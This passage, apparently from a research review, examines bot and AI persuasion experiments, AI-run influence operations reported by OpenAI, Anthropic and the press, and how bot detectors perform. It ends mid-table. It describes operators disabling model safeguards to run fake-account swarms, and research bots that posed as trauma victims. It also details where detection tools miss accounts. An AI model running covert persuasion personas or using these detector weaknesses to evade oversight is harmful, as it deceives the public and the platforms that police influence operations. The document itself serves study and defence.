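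Another reason to doubt the larger differences is that the followers in each group already followed between 4,600 and 6,800 accounts on average, so one tweet a day would have been easy to miss. The likes, however, produced notifications, which may be why they seemed to matter. Most of the predicted gains in Hunter and Zaman's networks depended on users passing messages on, but in this experiment only 18 users retweeted any of the bots.

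### Paying people to hear the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, avoided some of these problems by surveying people directly. In October 2017 they recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection $11 to follow a bot for a month. Participants knew that it was a bot, but not that it would retweet 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. The researchers paid them up to $18 more to take weekly quizzes, which were used to check whether they were reading the messages.

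Participants answered ten questions about policy on a seven-point scale before and after the experiment. Republicans whom the researchers invited to follow the liberal bot became 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those not invited. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The paper also gives a much larger figure of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. Much of the increase comes from the method of calculation, so it does not by itself show that reading more made the backfire worse. The method takes the average shift among everyone invited and attributes all of it to those who complied. A stricter definition of complying divides the same total among fewer people, which makes the effect on each of them appear larger.

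The experiment shows that a month of opposing messages can harden people's views, at least among Republicans paid to read them in 2017. It is weaker evidence about influence agents, which would choose their messages more carefully and would not identify themselves as bots. Bail and colleagues add that the politicians and commentators the bot retweeted are more extreme than ordinary voters, and that dislike of elites could explain the reaction.

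Exposure to opposing views can backfire, but later experiments on Facebook show that it does not do so reliably. During the 2020 American election, researchers reduced content from like-minded sources in the feeds of 23,377 users by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that these users saw more content from the other side, with no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which opposing news reduced hostility between the parties.

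### Who delivers a rebuke

A single reply from a bot can change behaviour. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) selected 242 white men who had tweeted a racist slur at someone and regularly used offensive language. A bot sent each man outside the control group one reply, reminding him that his words hurt real people. The bot appeared to be either white or black, and had either at most 10 followers or more than 500, most of them bought.

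Only the white bot with many followers made a significant difference. The 50 men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group over the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. By two months the effect was no longer detectable. A month's reduction is impressive for one sentence from a stranger. With about 50 men in each group, Munger could easily have missed smaller effects from the other bots.

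Follower counts made no clear difference to whether people followed an account back in Que and colleagues' data, but they seemed to matter when an account told people how to behave. An operator can buy a few hundred followers cheaply, but choosing a persona is riskier. Among the 84 men whose profiles showed a real name or photograph, none of the bots reduced use of the slur, and the black bot with few followers increased it.

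Munger measured what people wrote in public but did not ask what they believed, so the men may have learned only that people like them disapproved of the word. The laboratory conformity games had the same limit.

### Several accounts instead of one

An operator needs to know whether five bots posting a message once each would work better than one bot posting it five times. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, using 39 Twitter bots that posed as people in the San Francisco area. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. Together the bots gained about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several of them.

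In late 2014 the bots promoted eight harmless hashtags, such as one encouraging flu vaccination and another for sharing something good that had happened. The researchers compared two explanations of who retweeted them. In simple contagion, every post a user sees has the same chance of prompting a retweet, whoever sent it. If that chance is 1 percent, five posts have a 4.9 percent chance of prompting at least one retweet, whether they come from one account or five. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts the user sees posting the hashtag, and it climbs steeply once that number nears a threshold.

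The complex contagion model fitted the data better, whatever share of the bots' posts the researchers assumed people had seen, and even after a penalty for its extra parameters. This is the best field evidence that a group of accounts can achieve more than one account posting repeatedly, and it agrees with the laboratory finding that several AI agents persuade better than one.

However, Mønsted and colleagues did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. Someone who follows back five strangers may already be more willing to retweet strangers. The bots built their audience by following 100 to 200 accounts a day, favouring those with few followers or with "followback" in their descriptions, and dropping anyone who did not respond within a day. Some of those followers may have been bots, although the researchers removed the obvious ones. People's willingness to retweet a Thanksgiving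 hashtag is also weak evidence of how they would react to five accounts attacking a candidate.

### Small rewards on Reddit

More recent users may be harder to influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave symbolic awards to Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. An award places a badge on a post or comment and costs the giver about a dollar. Each award came from an account that looked either human or openly automated, with a short message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that they had won a lottery. Including a control group, the experiment had nine conditions of 263 to 275 users each, and 2,442 users in all.

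The researchers compared recipients' behavior in the 12 hours after the award with their behavior before it. None of the eight kinds of award made people post significantly more. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make recipients post less, in fewer words and with a less positive tone. When the apparent human praised someone's morals, that person's later posts received more votes, which was the only sign of influence spreading to other users.

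None of these effects is secure. On average, one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will pass the usual test by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to use a stricter standard to account for the number of comparisons, but dropped it after seeing mostly null results. They acknowledge that the positive effect does not meet that standard.

The clearest result was that people wrote back in private messages. Recipients were significantly more likely to message the apparent human than the bot, and more likely to do so after praise for their logic or morals than after a lottery win. An influence agent could use these replies to start the kind of long private conversation in which AI persuades best. The experiment does not show that such conversations would change anyone's opinions.

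### The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on unwitting users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. Language models wrote the comments, and the researchers checked them before posting.

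The researchers measured success by the delta, a symbol that a poster gives to a commenter who has changed or seriously challenged the poster's view. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. According to the news site iAfrica, the researchers described the AI's comments in a draft paper as three to six times more persuasive than people's.

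An advantage of that size is conceivable, since AI changed people's views almost three times as much as ordinary online workers did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the Zurich figures are weak evidence for it. According to the technology company VIVE, the team selected the posts and randomly assigned each of 1,061 discussions to one of three ways of writing comments. This allows a fair comparison among the three, but not with human commenters, who chose where to reply and how much effort to put in.

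The accounts' success rate also depends on whether it is measured per comment or per discussion. They earned a delta for 7.7 percent of their comments, but if each delta came from a different discussion, they earned one in 12.9 percent of discussions. An account that comments more than once in a discussion has more chances to earn a delta than a person who comments once.

A delta is also a public gesture in a forum whose members have asked to be challenged. An author can award one for a good point without changing their overall opinion. The project did not survey authors before and after, so it could not distinguish these awards from real changes of opinion, and it had no evidence of how long any change lasted. People who never asked for a debate would probably be harder to persuade.

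Some comments also relied on invented experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Nobody can tell whether the argument or the false testimony persuaded the people who awarded deltas to these comments.

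According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Some users may have had suspicions they didn't voice, but the accounts operated for four months in a closely moderated forum without being exposed.

### The objections to it, and the university's response

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They then told their members and complained to the university. Another language model had guessed some users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the comments could be tailored to them. Users had not consented, though iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI falsely stated that they had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

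Ben Lee, who heads Reddit's legal team, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits of studying persuasive AI outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

Ho (2025) reports that a university spokeswoman confirmed to the Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. One of the project's four studies concerned the use of chatbots in online forums. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that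 the university also told reporters the researchers would not publish the results. The persuasion figures therefore lack the scrutiny that publication would have brought.

### When covert bots are acceptable in research

Most of these experiments deceived people. Krafft, Macy and Pentland pointed out in *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), years before the Zurich case, that asking people for consent tells them the account is fake, which can ruin the experiment. American research rules allow scientists to skip consent if the risk is very low and asking would be difficult. Krafft and colleagues recommend weighing harm against benefit in each case, following the platform's rules unless the research question can't be answered otherwise, and revealing the deception afterwards, perhaps on the bot's own profile.

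By that standard, the Reddit awards are fairly easy to defend. Oda and colleagues avoided sensitive subjects and complimented people. Once the awards appeared to bring no benefit, they decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify. Munger neither asked the men for consent nor told them about the experiment afterwards. He argued that a rebuke from a stranger is a normal part of using Twitter, and that revealing himself to people with a record of harassment would have put him at risk.

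The pacing-and-leading experiment is harder to judge. MIT's review board approved it, and it aimed to reduce hostility to immigrants. But for a month its account sent several hundred people messages such as one linking Muslim migration to sex attacks in a German city. The Zurich accounts went further by inventing traumatic experiences and profiling individuals, which is hard to describe as very low risk.

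Disclosure avoids some of this. Bail and colleagues obtained consent and told participants they were following a bot. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which language-model bots encouraged Twitter users to follow news organisations. The bots' profiles stated that their purpose was to share reliable news. But researchers can't use an openly automated account to test how people respond to one they believe is human.

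Platforms could run better experiments because they control the feed and record what everyone sees, but they rarely let outsiders run them. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using networks such as Bluesky, where outside developers can build their own feeds and apps. Researchers could vary what volunteers see in an experimental feed, without releasing covert accounts among people who had not agreed to take part.

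### Putting follow-back rates into the models

Hunter and Zaman's calculations began with an agent that already had 100 well-chosen followers. At Yang and colleagues' rate of 19.3 percent, an agent would need to approach about 518 accounts to gain 100 followers who stay for the whole campaign. One of Mønsted and colleagues' bots, following 100 to 200 accounts a day, could have approached that many in under a week.

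Getting the right 100 followers is much harder. An agent that approaches the 100 people picked by a greedy algorithm should expect about 19 to follow back, and it must fill the other places from further down the list. The best targets may also be less willing than average. In Que and colleagues' last test, people with ten times as many followers had roughly half the odds of following back. Halving the odds lowers a follow-back rate of 19.3 percent to about 11 percent, so gaining 100 such followers would take nearly 900 approaches. The estimate comes from people interested in art or Morocco, and political users with large audiences could be more or less cautious.

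An agent may also have little influence on the followers it does win. In Hunter and Zaman's model, an account's influence on a follower depends on its share of the posts that follower sees. That share was a third for the bot that Ana followed. Yang and colleagues' subjects followed about 6,000 accounts on average. If all of those accounts post as often as the agent, it supplies one post in 6,000 and would directly move someone with an opinion of 0 by less than 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranked feed could show the agent's posts more often, particularly to people who respond to them.

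An agent would gain most from people who follow few accounts, so that its posts carry weight with them, and who have many followers to pass the new opinion on to. In Que and colleagues' data, these people were the least likely to follow back.

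## What is known from real influence campaigns

The people who run real campaigns have more time and money than researchers, and they don't need approval from an ethics board. Hardly any records of these campaigns include evidence of what readers thought before and after seeing the posts. The most informative exception is a study of the fake American accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016.

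### Who received the Russian posts in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov asked them about politics in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. With their consent, the researchers also collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, about 1.2 billion posts. Twitter later published lists of accounts that it linked to foreign governments, so the researchers could count the posts from those accounts in each user's feed. They could not tell whether the user had scrolled far enough to see them.

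The campaign reached many people, but a small group received most of its posts. About 63 percent of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests that about 32 million American Twitter users did. But 1 percent of respondents, or about 15 people, received 70 percent of the Russian posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, feeds contained an average of about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The average of 4 overstates what most respondents received, because in any given week at least half had no Russian posts.

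By election day, 75 to 80 percent of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary users rather than directly from a Russian account. The Russian accounts therefore got far more help from users passing on their posts than Yang and colleagues' bots did. But the posts circulated mainly among people who probably agreed with them already. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Most of the Russian accounts also had very little reach, since 1 percent of them supplied 89 percent of the posts in people's feeds.

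To look for an effect, Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April with their answers just before the election. This removes lasting differences between people, such as Republicans starting out closer to Donald Trump. The questions covered political ideology and eight issues, including tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. They also covered where respondents thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, because the campaign may have aimed to make the two sides seem further apart.

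People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move detectably further towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

### What the null result can rule out

A study can find no effect because there isn't one or because the study is too small to detect one. Eady and colleagues therefore calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of their 18 attitude measures, they could reject an association of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

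That would rule out an effect as large as the 0.36 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues got from one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. It would not rule out the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched people to X's algorithmic feed, or the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. These comparisons are rough because the studies measured different things, but they show that "no detectable change" is compatible with effects as large as those found in some other experiments.

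Trump won Wisconsin, one of the deciding states, by 0.77 points. The top of the interval for the voting result is a gain of 0.78 points for Trump. That would have moved the margin among Twitter users by about 1.6 points, because each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes. Only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted as often as everyone else, the overall margin would have moved by about 0.33 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin. This calculation assumes that the state resembled the country and that people who saw the posts didn't persuade anyone offline.

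The study is much weaker evidence about what would happen if such posts reached undecided people. Exposure was not random, and the people who received most of the posts were strong Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Trump. Hunter and Zaman's algorithm would have chosen very different targets. Estimates for heavy exposure depend on a few dozen respondents at most. Eady and colleagues also relied on Twitter's lists of Russian accounts, so if Twitter missed some, they may have counted people who saw posts from those accounts as unexposed.

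The study covers one platform and does not examine Russia's alleged hacking and release of embarrassing documents. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

### AI takes over parts of the work

The Internet Research Agency paid people to invent American personas and write their posts. Software had taken over some of this work by July 2024, when the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. The state broadcaster RT had developed the system, and the FSB, Russia's security service, operated it. AI helped create the fictitious profiles, many of them for supposed Americans, and the operators used them to promote the Russian government's positions. The FBI and its American, Canadian and Dutch partners published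 a technical description so that platforms could look for similar accounts, and X suspended the bot farm's remaining accounts. The 2016 accounts varied greatly in reach, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people read them.

Two months earlier OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had published its first report on influence operations. Groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write comments, invent names and biographies for fake accounts and fix computer code. According to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI found that AI had helped the groups produce more content with fewer errors, but that the groups had not drawn significant engagement from real people.

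Propagandists can use AI to publish more articles without making them less persuasive. Morgan Wack and colleagues showed this in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article about a Russian-linked propaganda site that began using a language model. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and Americans in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have found the site on their own.

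Also in 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described a commercial service that came closer to an influence agent. The service used Claude to write comments for more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when each account should like, comment on, share or ignore a post. It promoted moderate political views for several clients and tried to keep its accounts active for a long time rather than make posts go viral. This approach resembles the opening stage of a gradual campaign in the bounded-confidence models. Anthropic reported that the accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real users and that none of the content had gone viral.

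### Agents that ran whole campaigns

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns with very little human involvement (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The operators downloaded Chinese open models, which anyone can modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards against creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

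American officials, who spoke anonymously, called this one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns, which the reporters called crude, had several features of an AI swarm, including coordination, autonomy and accounts on several platforms. It is less clear whether the agents remembered past exchanges or changed their approach when people ignored them.

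One of the Israeli groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been studying how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models.

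The posts alone can't show whether this was a test or an attempt to inflame the debate, because posting on both sides would fit either. Even a test would have raised the same objection about consent as the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments, which were meant to boost engagement, had not been very successful. He had a reason to play down their effect, but the high share of accounts that didn't work suggests that getting and keeping usable accounts is still an obstacle when AI does the writing.

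Meta had reported a similar change in August. It described AI as part of automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention", according to The Jerusalem Post. A system that does all three can still fail to attract readers.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

X announced in August 2026 that it had found 200,000 Chinese bots. Only 200 of them focused on opposing the data centres that AI companies are building in the United States, according to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* (Moon, 2026). Many Americans worry about data centres for their own reasons, such as electricity prices. These figures don't show how much of the opposition came from China or whether the 200 accounts had any audience.

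OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign in detail. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed AI for rising electricity bills, and apparently fake X accounts posted these with links to genuine news stories. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Their internal reports described plans for believable personas with everyday interests, and for accounts that would amplify each other while looking independent.

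Despite this planning, OpenAI found no evidence that the material had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it is hardly a neutral judge of their opponents. But if it wanted to blame China for the opposition, it would have had reason to exaggerate the campaign's success, which makes this finding more credible.

The same report describes a second group, which criticised American tariffs. Its accounts interacted with others that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI caught accounts from the two sets quoting the same post. Those accounts had few or no followers, so the quality of their arguments hardly mattered.

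### How OpenAI rates the campaigns it catches

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo developed for the Brookings Institution, to sort influence campaigns into six categories. In category 1, a campaign stays on one platform and nobody outside it picks up the message. Higher categories require the message to spread to real communities on several platforms, then to news media, and then to prominent people. Category 6 is for campaigns that provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

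Three of the operations that OpenAI rated in 2026 were Russian or Iranian. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that promoted misattributed academic research. OpenAI called it the core of a Russian operation. Most of its social media posts received few views, but Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the operation's Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

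In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one operation from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also produced batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies.

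The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged email from the education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

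| Operation | What it spread | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, on tariffs and technology | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| Iranian | Social media comments | 2 |
| Russian, Burke Institute | Posts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian | Articles under invented names | 4 |
| Russian, in Latin America | Forgeries and a fake research centre | 5 |

In the Iranian case, the same people using the same AI tools did much better with articles than with comments. Articles that editors accepted reached an existing audience, while the fake accounts had to build their own. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The ratings exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because the scale puts messages that reach news media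 in a higher category.

OpenAI put the Russian operation in category 5, the highest it has given, because a politician responded in public. That response involved no follow-backs or large bot network. The rating doesn't measure changes in opinion about Ukraine, so a high category doesn't mean that many people changed their minds.

The ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation in category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that people had shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

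### Changing the conversation instead of people's minds

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article about how AI is changing influence operations, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity of campaigns and improve their quality. It is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The simplest reading of the evidence is that most of them fail to persuade. Another is that researchers have been measuring the wrong outcome, since an operator may gain more by changing what people talk about than by changing their opinions.

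Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University defend the second reading in an interview, Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They and their colleagues studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and uses social media influencers to introduce them to communities likely to believe them. They followed 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One was that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

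These stories contained words, such as "Cartier" and "yacht", that people hardly ever used in posts about Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore compare the share of X posts about him that used those words in the weeks before and after each story appeared. The share started close to zero. In the week after a story's release, an average of about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy were about that story.

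The sudden interest in Zelenskyy and Cartier is strong evidence that the campaign changed the conversation, because little else would explain it. It does not show how many people believed the stories, because a count of posts mentioning Cartier includes posts that debunk the story and any from the campaign's own accounts. In the IO Factory simulation, the volume of conversation was a poor guide to how much beliefs had changed.

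Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds because policymakers may mistake what people post for what the public thinks. This is the same mechanism as synthetic consensus. It is plausible, but researchers can't test it by counting posts. They would have to ask politicians or their staff what they believe voters think, before and after a story spreads, and compare the answers with surveys of the voters.

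The second reading also explains little about the campaigns that reached almost nobody. An account with no followers can change neither the conversation nor people's opinions. And if we assume that operators secretly had another aim whenever a campaign failed to persuade, no result could count as a failure. Claims about an operator's aims need separate evidence, such as internal documents.

Such documents can be unreliable. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI concluded that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". People whose pay or status depends on apparent success have a reason to exaggerate it, so a government's continued funding of campaigns is weak evidence that they work.

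Crude networks of fake accounts have mostly failed to get an audience. A few campaigns that relied on influencers, editors or politicians got attention, but nobody has measured how much they changed what people believe.

### Seeing only the campaigns that someone caught

All of these cases are public because someone discovered them, and campaigns that stay hidden may be very different. Suppose that 80 out of 100 campaigns are crude and reach 1,000 people each, while the other 20 are careful and reach 100,000 each. The average reach is then 20,800 people. The table shows what investigators would conclude if they caught one kind more easily than the other.

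| Campaigns caught | Cases on record | Average reach on record |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the crude ones, 1 in 20 of the careful ones | 41 | About 3,400 |
| 1 in 20 of the crude ones, half of the careful ones | 14 | About 71,700 |

People usually worry that clumsy campaigns dominate the record, making influence operations look weaker than they are. But the record can also be biased the other way, because a message that spreads widely attracts journalists and fact-checkers. We can't tell from the record alone which bias is stronger, so we shouldn't conclude either that campaigns generally fail or that the successful ones must be hidden.

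How investigators find a campaign also affects what they learn about it. AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, including work that never appears on social media. DiResta cites Anthropic's September 2026 report that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Linvill told NPR that the Russian operation in Latin America was caught partly because its staff used ChatGPT for office work.

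An operator who runs an open model on its own computers leaves no usage records with an AI company. The agents in the New York Times investigation ran on open models, and according to OpenAI's June report, Chinese strategy favours locally run Chinese models. Companies' threat reports may therefore miss a growing share of the most automated campaigns. A list of operations that used ChatGPT or Claude can't show how common such campaigns are overall.

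Researchers found the fox8 botnet, a network of AI-run Twitter accounts, because some of its posts included a chatbot's stock refusals. Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, discussed on a Lawfare podcast, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Such documents can reveal a system whose accounts nobody has spotted, but a company may overstate what its product can do.

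Officials and researchers feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan campaigns against the American midterm elections of November 2026. In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that it wasn't clear whether those governments were doing so.

Outsiders have also lost some of their ability to check such claims. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) uses X's announcement about Chinese bots to draw attention to the American research and government bodies that no longer do this work, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. She has a personal stake in the argument because she helped run an election research partnership that critics accused of censorship, but the loss of data affects sceptics as well. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), DiResta examines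 a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. She finds that the evidence didn't show this, and that shrinking access to platform data made it harder to find out.

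## How well existing detectors find these accounts

Several known campaigns were exposed because their operators were careless, but platforms and researchers can't count on that. Software can also score accounts one at a time, search for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, or recognise AI-written text, and people can judge accounts for themselves.

Any of these methods can miss accounts it should find or flag genuine users by mistake. Recall is the share of target accounts that a detector finds. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are target accounts. A detector that flags every account has perfect recall but very poor precision.

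### Scoring one account at a time

The best-known tool for scoring single accounts is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. It calculates more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections, and compares them with those of accounts already labelled as bots or humans. The higher the resulting score, the more likely the account is to be a bot. Botometer's makers advised against treating every account above a fixed cutoff as a bot, but social scientists who wanted to count bots had to choose a cutoff.

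Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. The sample also included accounts that Botometer's makers had used to train it. The researchers collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019, then resampled the data so that 15 percent of the accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time.

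With a cutoff of 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) taken from an earlier study, Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots. It wrongly flagged only about 2.5 percent of the people, but people far outnumbered bots, so 41 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to people. When all the humans in the test were German politicians, 76 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90 percent of the bots.

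The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the self-described bots scored above the cutoff on at least one day and below it on another, so two studies of the same accounts could have reached different counts.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had flagged and found one who had automatically shared her Facebook posts on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. A later version of Botometer performed better, though Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English. Their test used an estimate by Botometer's makers that 15 percent of accounts were bots. If bots were rarer than that, an even larger share of the flagged accounts would have been human.

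### Why benchmark scores are too high

Researchers have reported nearly perfect results for many classifiers on standard datasets of labelled Twitter accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that those results are due more to how the datasets were collected and labelled than to the quality of the classifiers.

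One of the most widely used datasets contains 3,474 human accounts and 10,894 bots. The best published model for it, a deep neural network, made almost no mistakes. Hays and colleagues got 98 percent of the accounts right by checking whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose researchers had found people by searching for that word. A model trained on this dataset can therefore score very well by learning how the researchers found the humans, and learn very little about bots.

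In another dataset, classifying accounts by whether Twitter had verified them was 82 percent accurate, five percentage points below the best model. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

Hays and colleagues repeated the exercise on other datasets, using rules made of at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. These rules came within five percentage points of the best model on seven of the ten datasets that had a published result to compare with.

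These results do not seem to mean that bots are easy to recognise. If bots had a few obvious features in common, a classifier that learned them from several datasets should recognise bots in a new one. Hays and colleagues tested this ten times, each time training a more complex classifier on nine datasets and trying it on the tenth. They averaged its accuracy on bots and its accuracy on humans, so guessing would score 50 percent. The classifier scored between 52 and 57 percent in six of the tests. It did much better in a few others, mostly where the tenth dataset had accounts or collection methods in common with the other nine.

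The labels are also unreliable. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, cited by Hays and colleagues, examined individual accounts in popular datasets and found many real people labelled as bots. A classifier that repeats those mistakes is scored as correct.

### Searching for improbable similarity

An influence agent may look ordinary on its own, but when an operator runs dozens of accounts for one purpose, they can be similar in ways that would rarely happen by chance. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method that uses these similarities to find coordinated accounts without labelled examples.

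The researcher first chooses a kind of behaviour that independent users should seldom share, such as retweeting the same obscure posts. A program then links each account to every post it retweeted. Rare posts count for more than popular ones, because thousands of strangers may retweet the same celebrity. In the usual form of this weighting,

weight = times the account shared the post × log(number of accounts ÷ number that shared the post)

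Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts, and three of them, Ana, Ben and Carla, have each retweeted three posts once. All three retweeted a popular post that 500 accounts shared, which has a weight of 0.3 (using base-10 logarithms). Their other two retweets are of posts that only ten accounts shared, each with a weight of 2. Ana and Ben have one of these rare posts in common, while Ana and Carla have none.

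The program next calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two accounts' weights for each post, adds up the results, and divides the total by the combined size of the two lists of weights. The division keeps accounts from looking similar just because they retweet a lot. For Ana and Ben, this gives (0.3² + 2²) ÷ (0.3² + 2² + 2²), or about 0.51.

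| Pair | Retweets in common | Similarity if all posts count equally | Similarity if rare posts count more |
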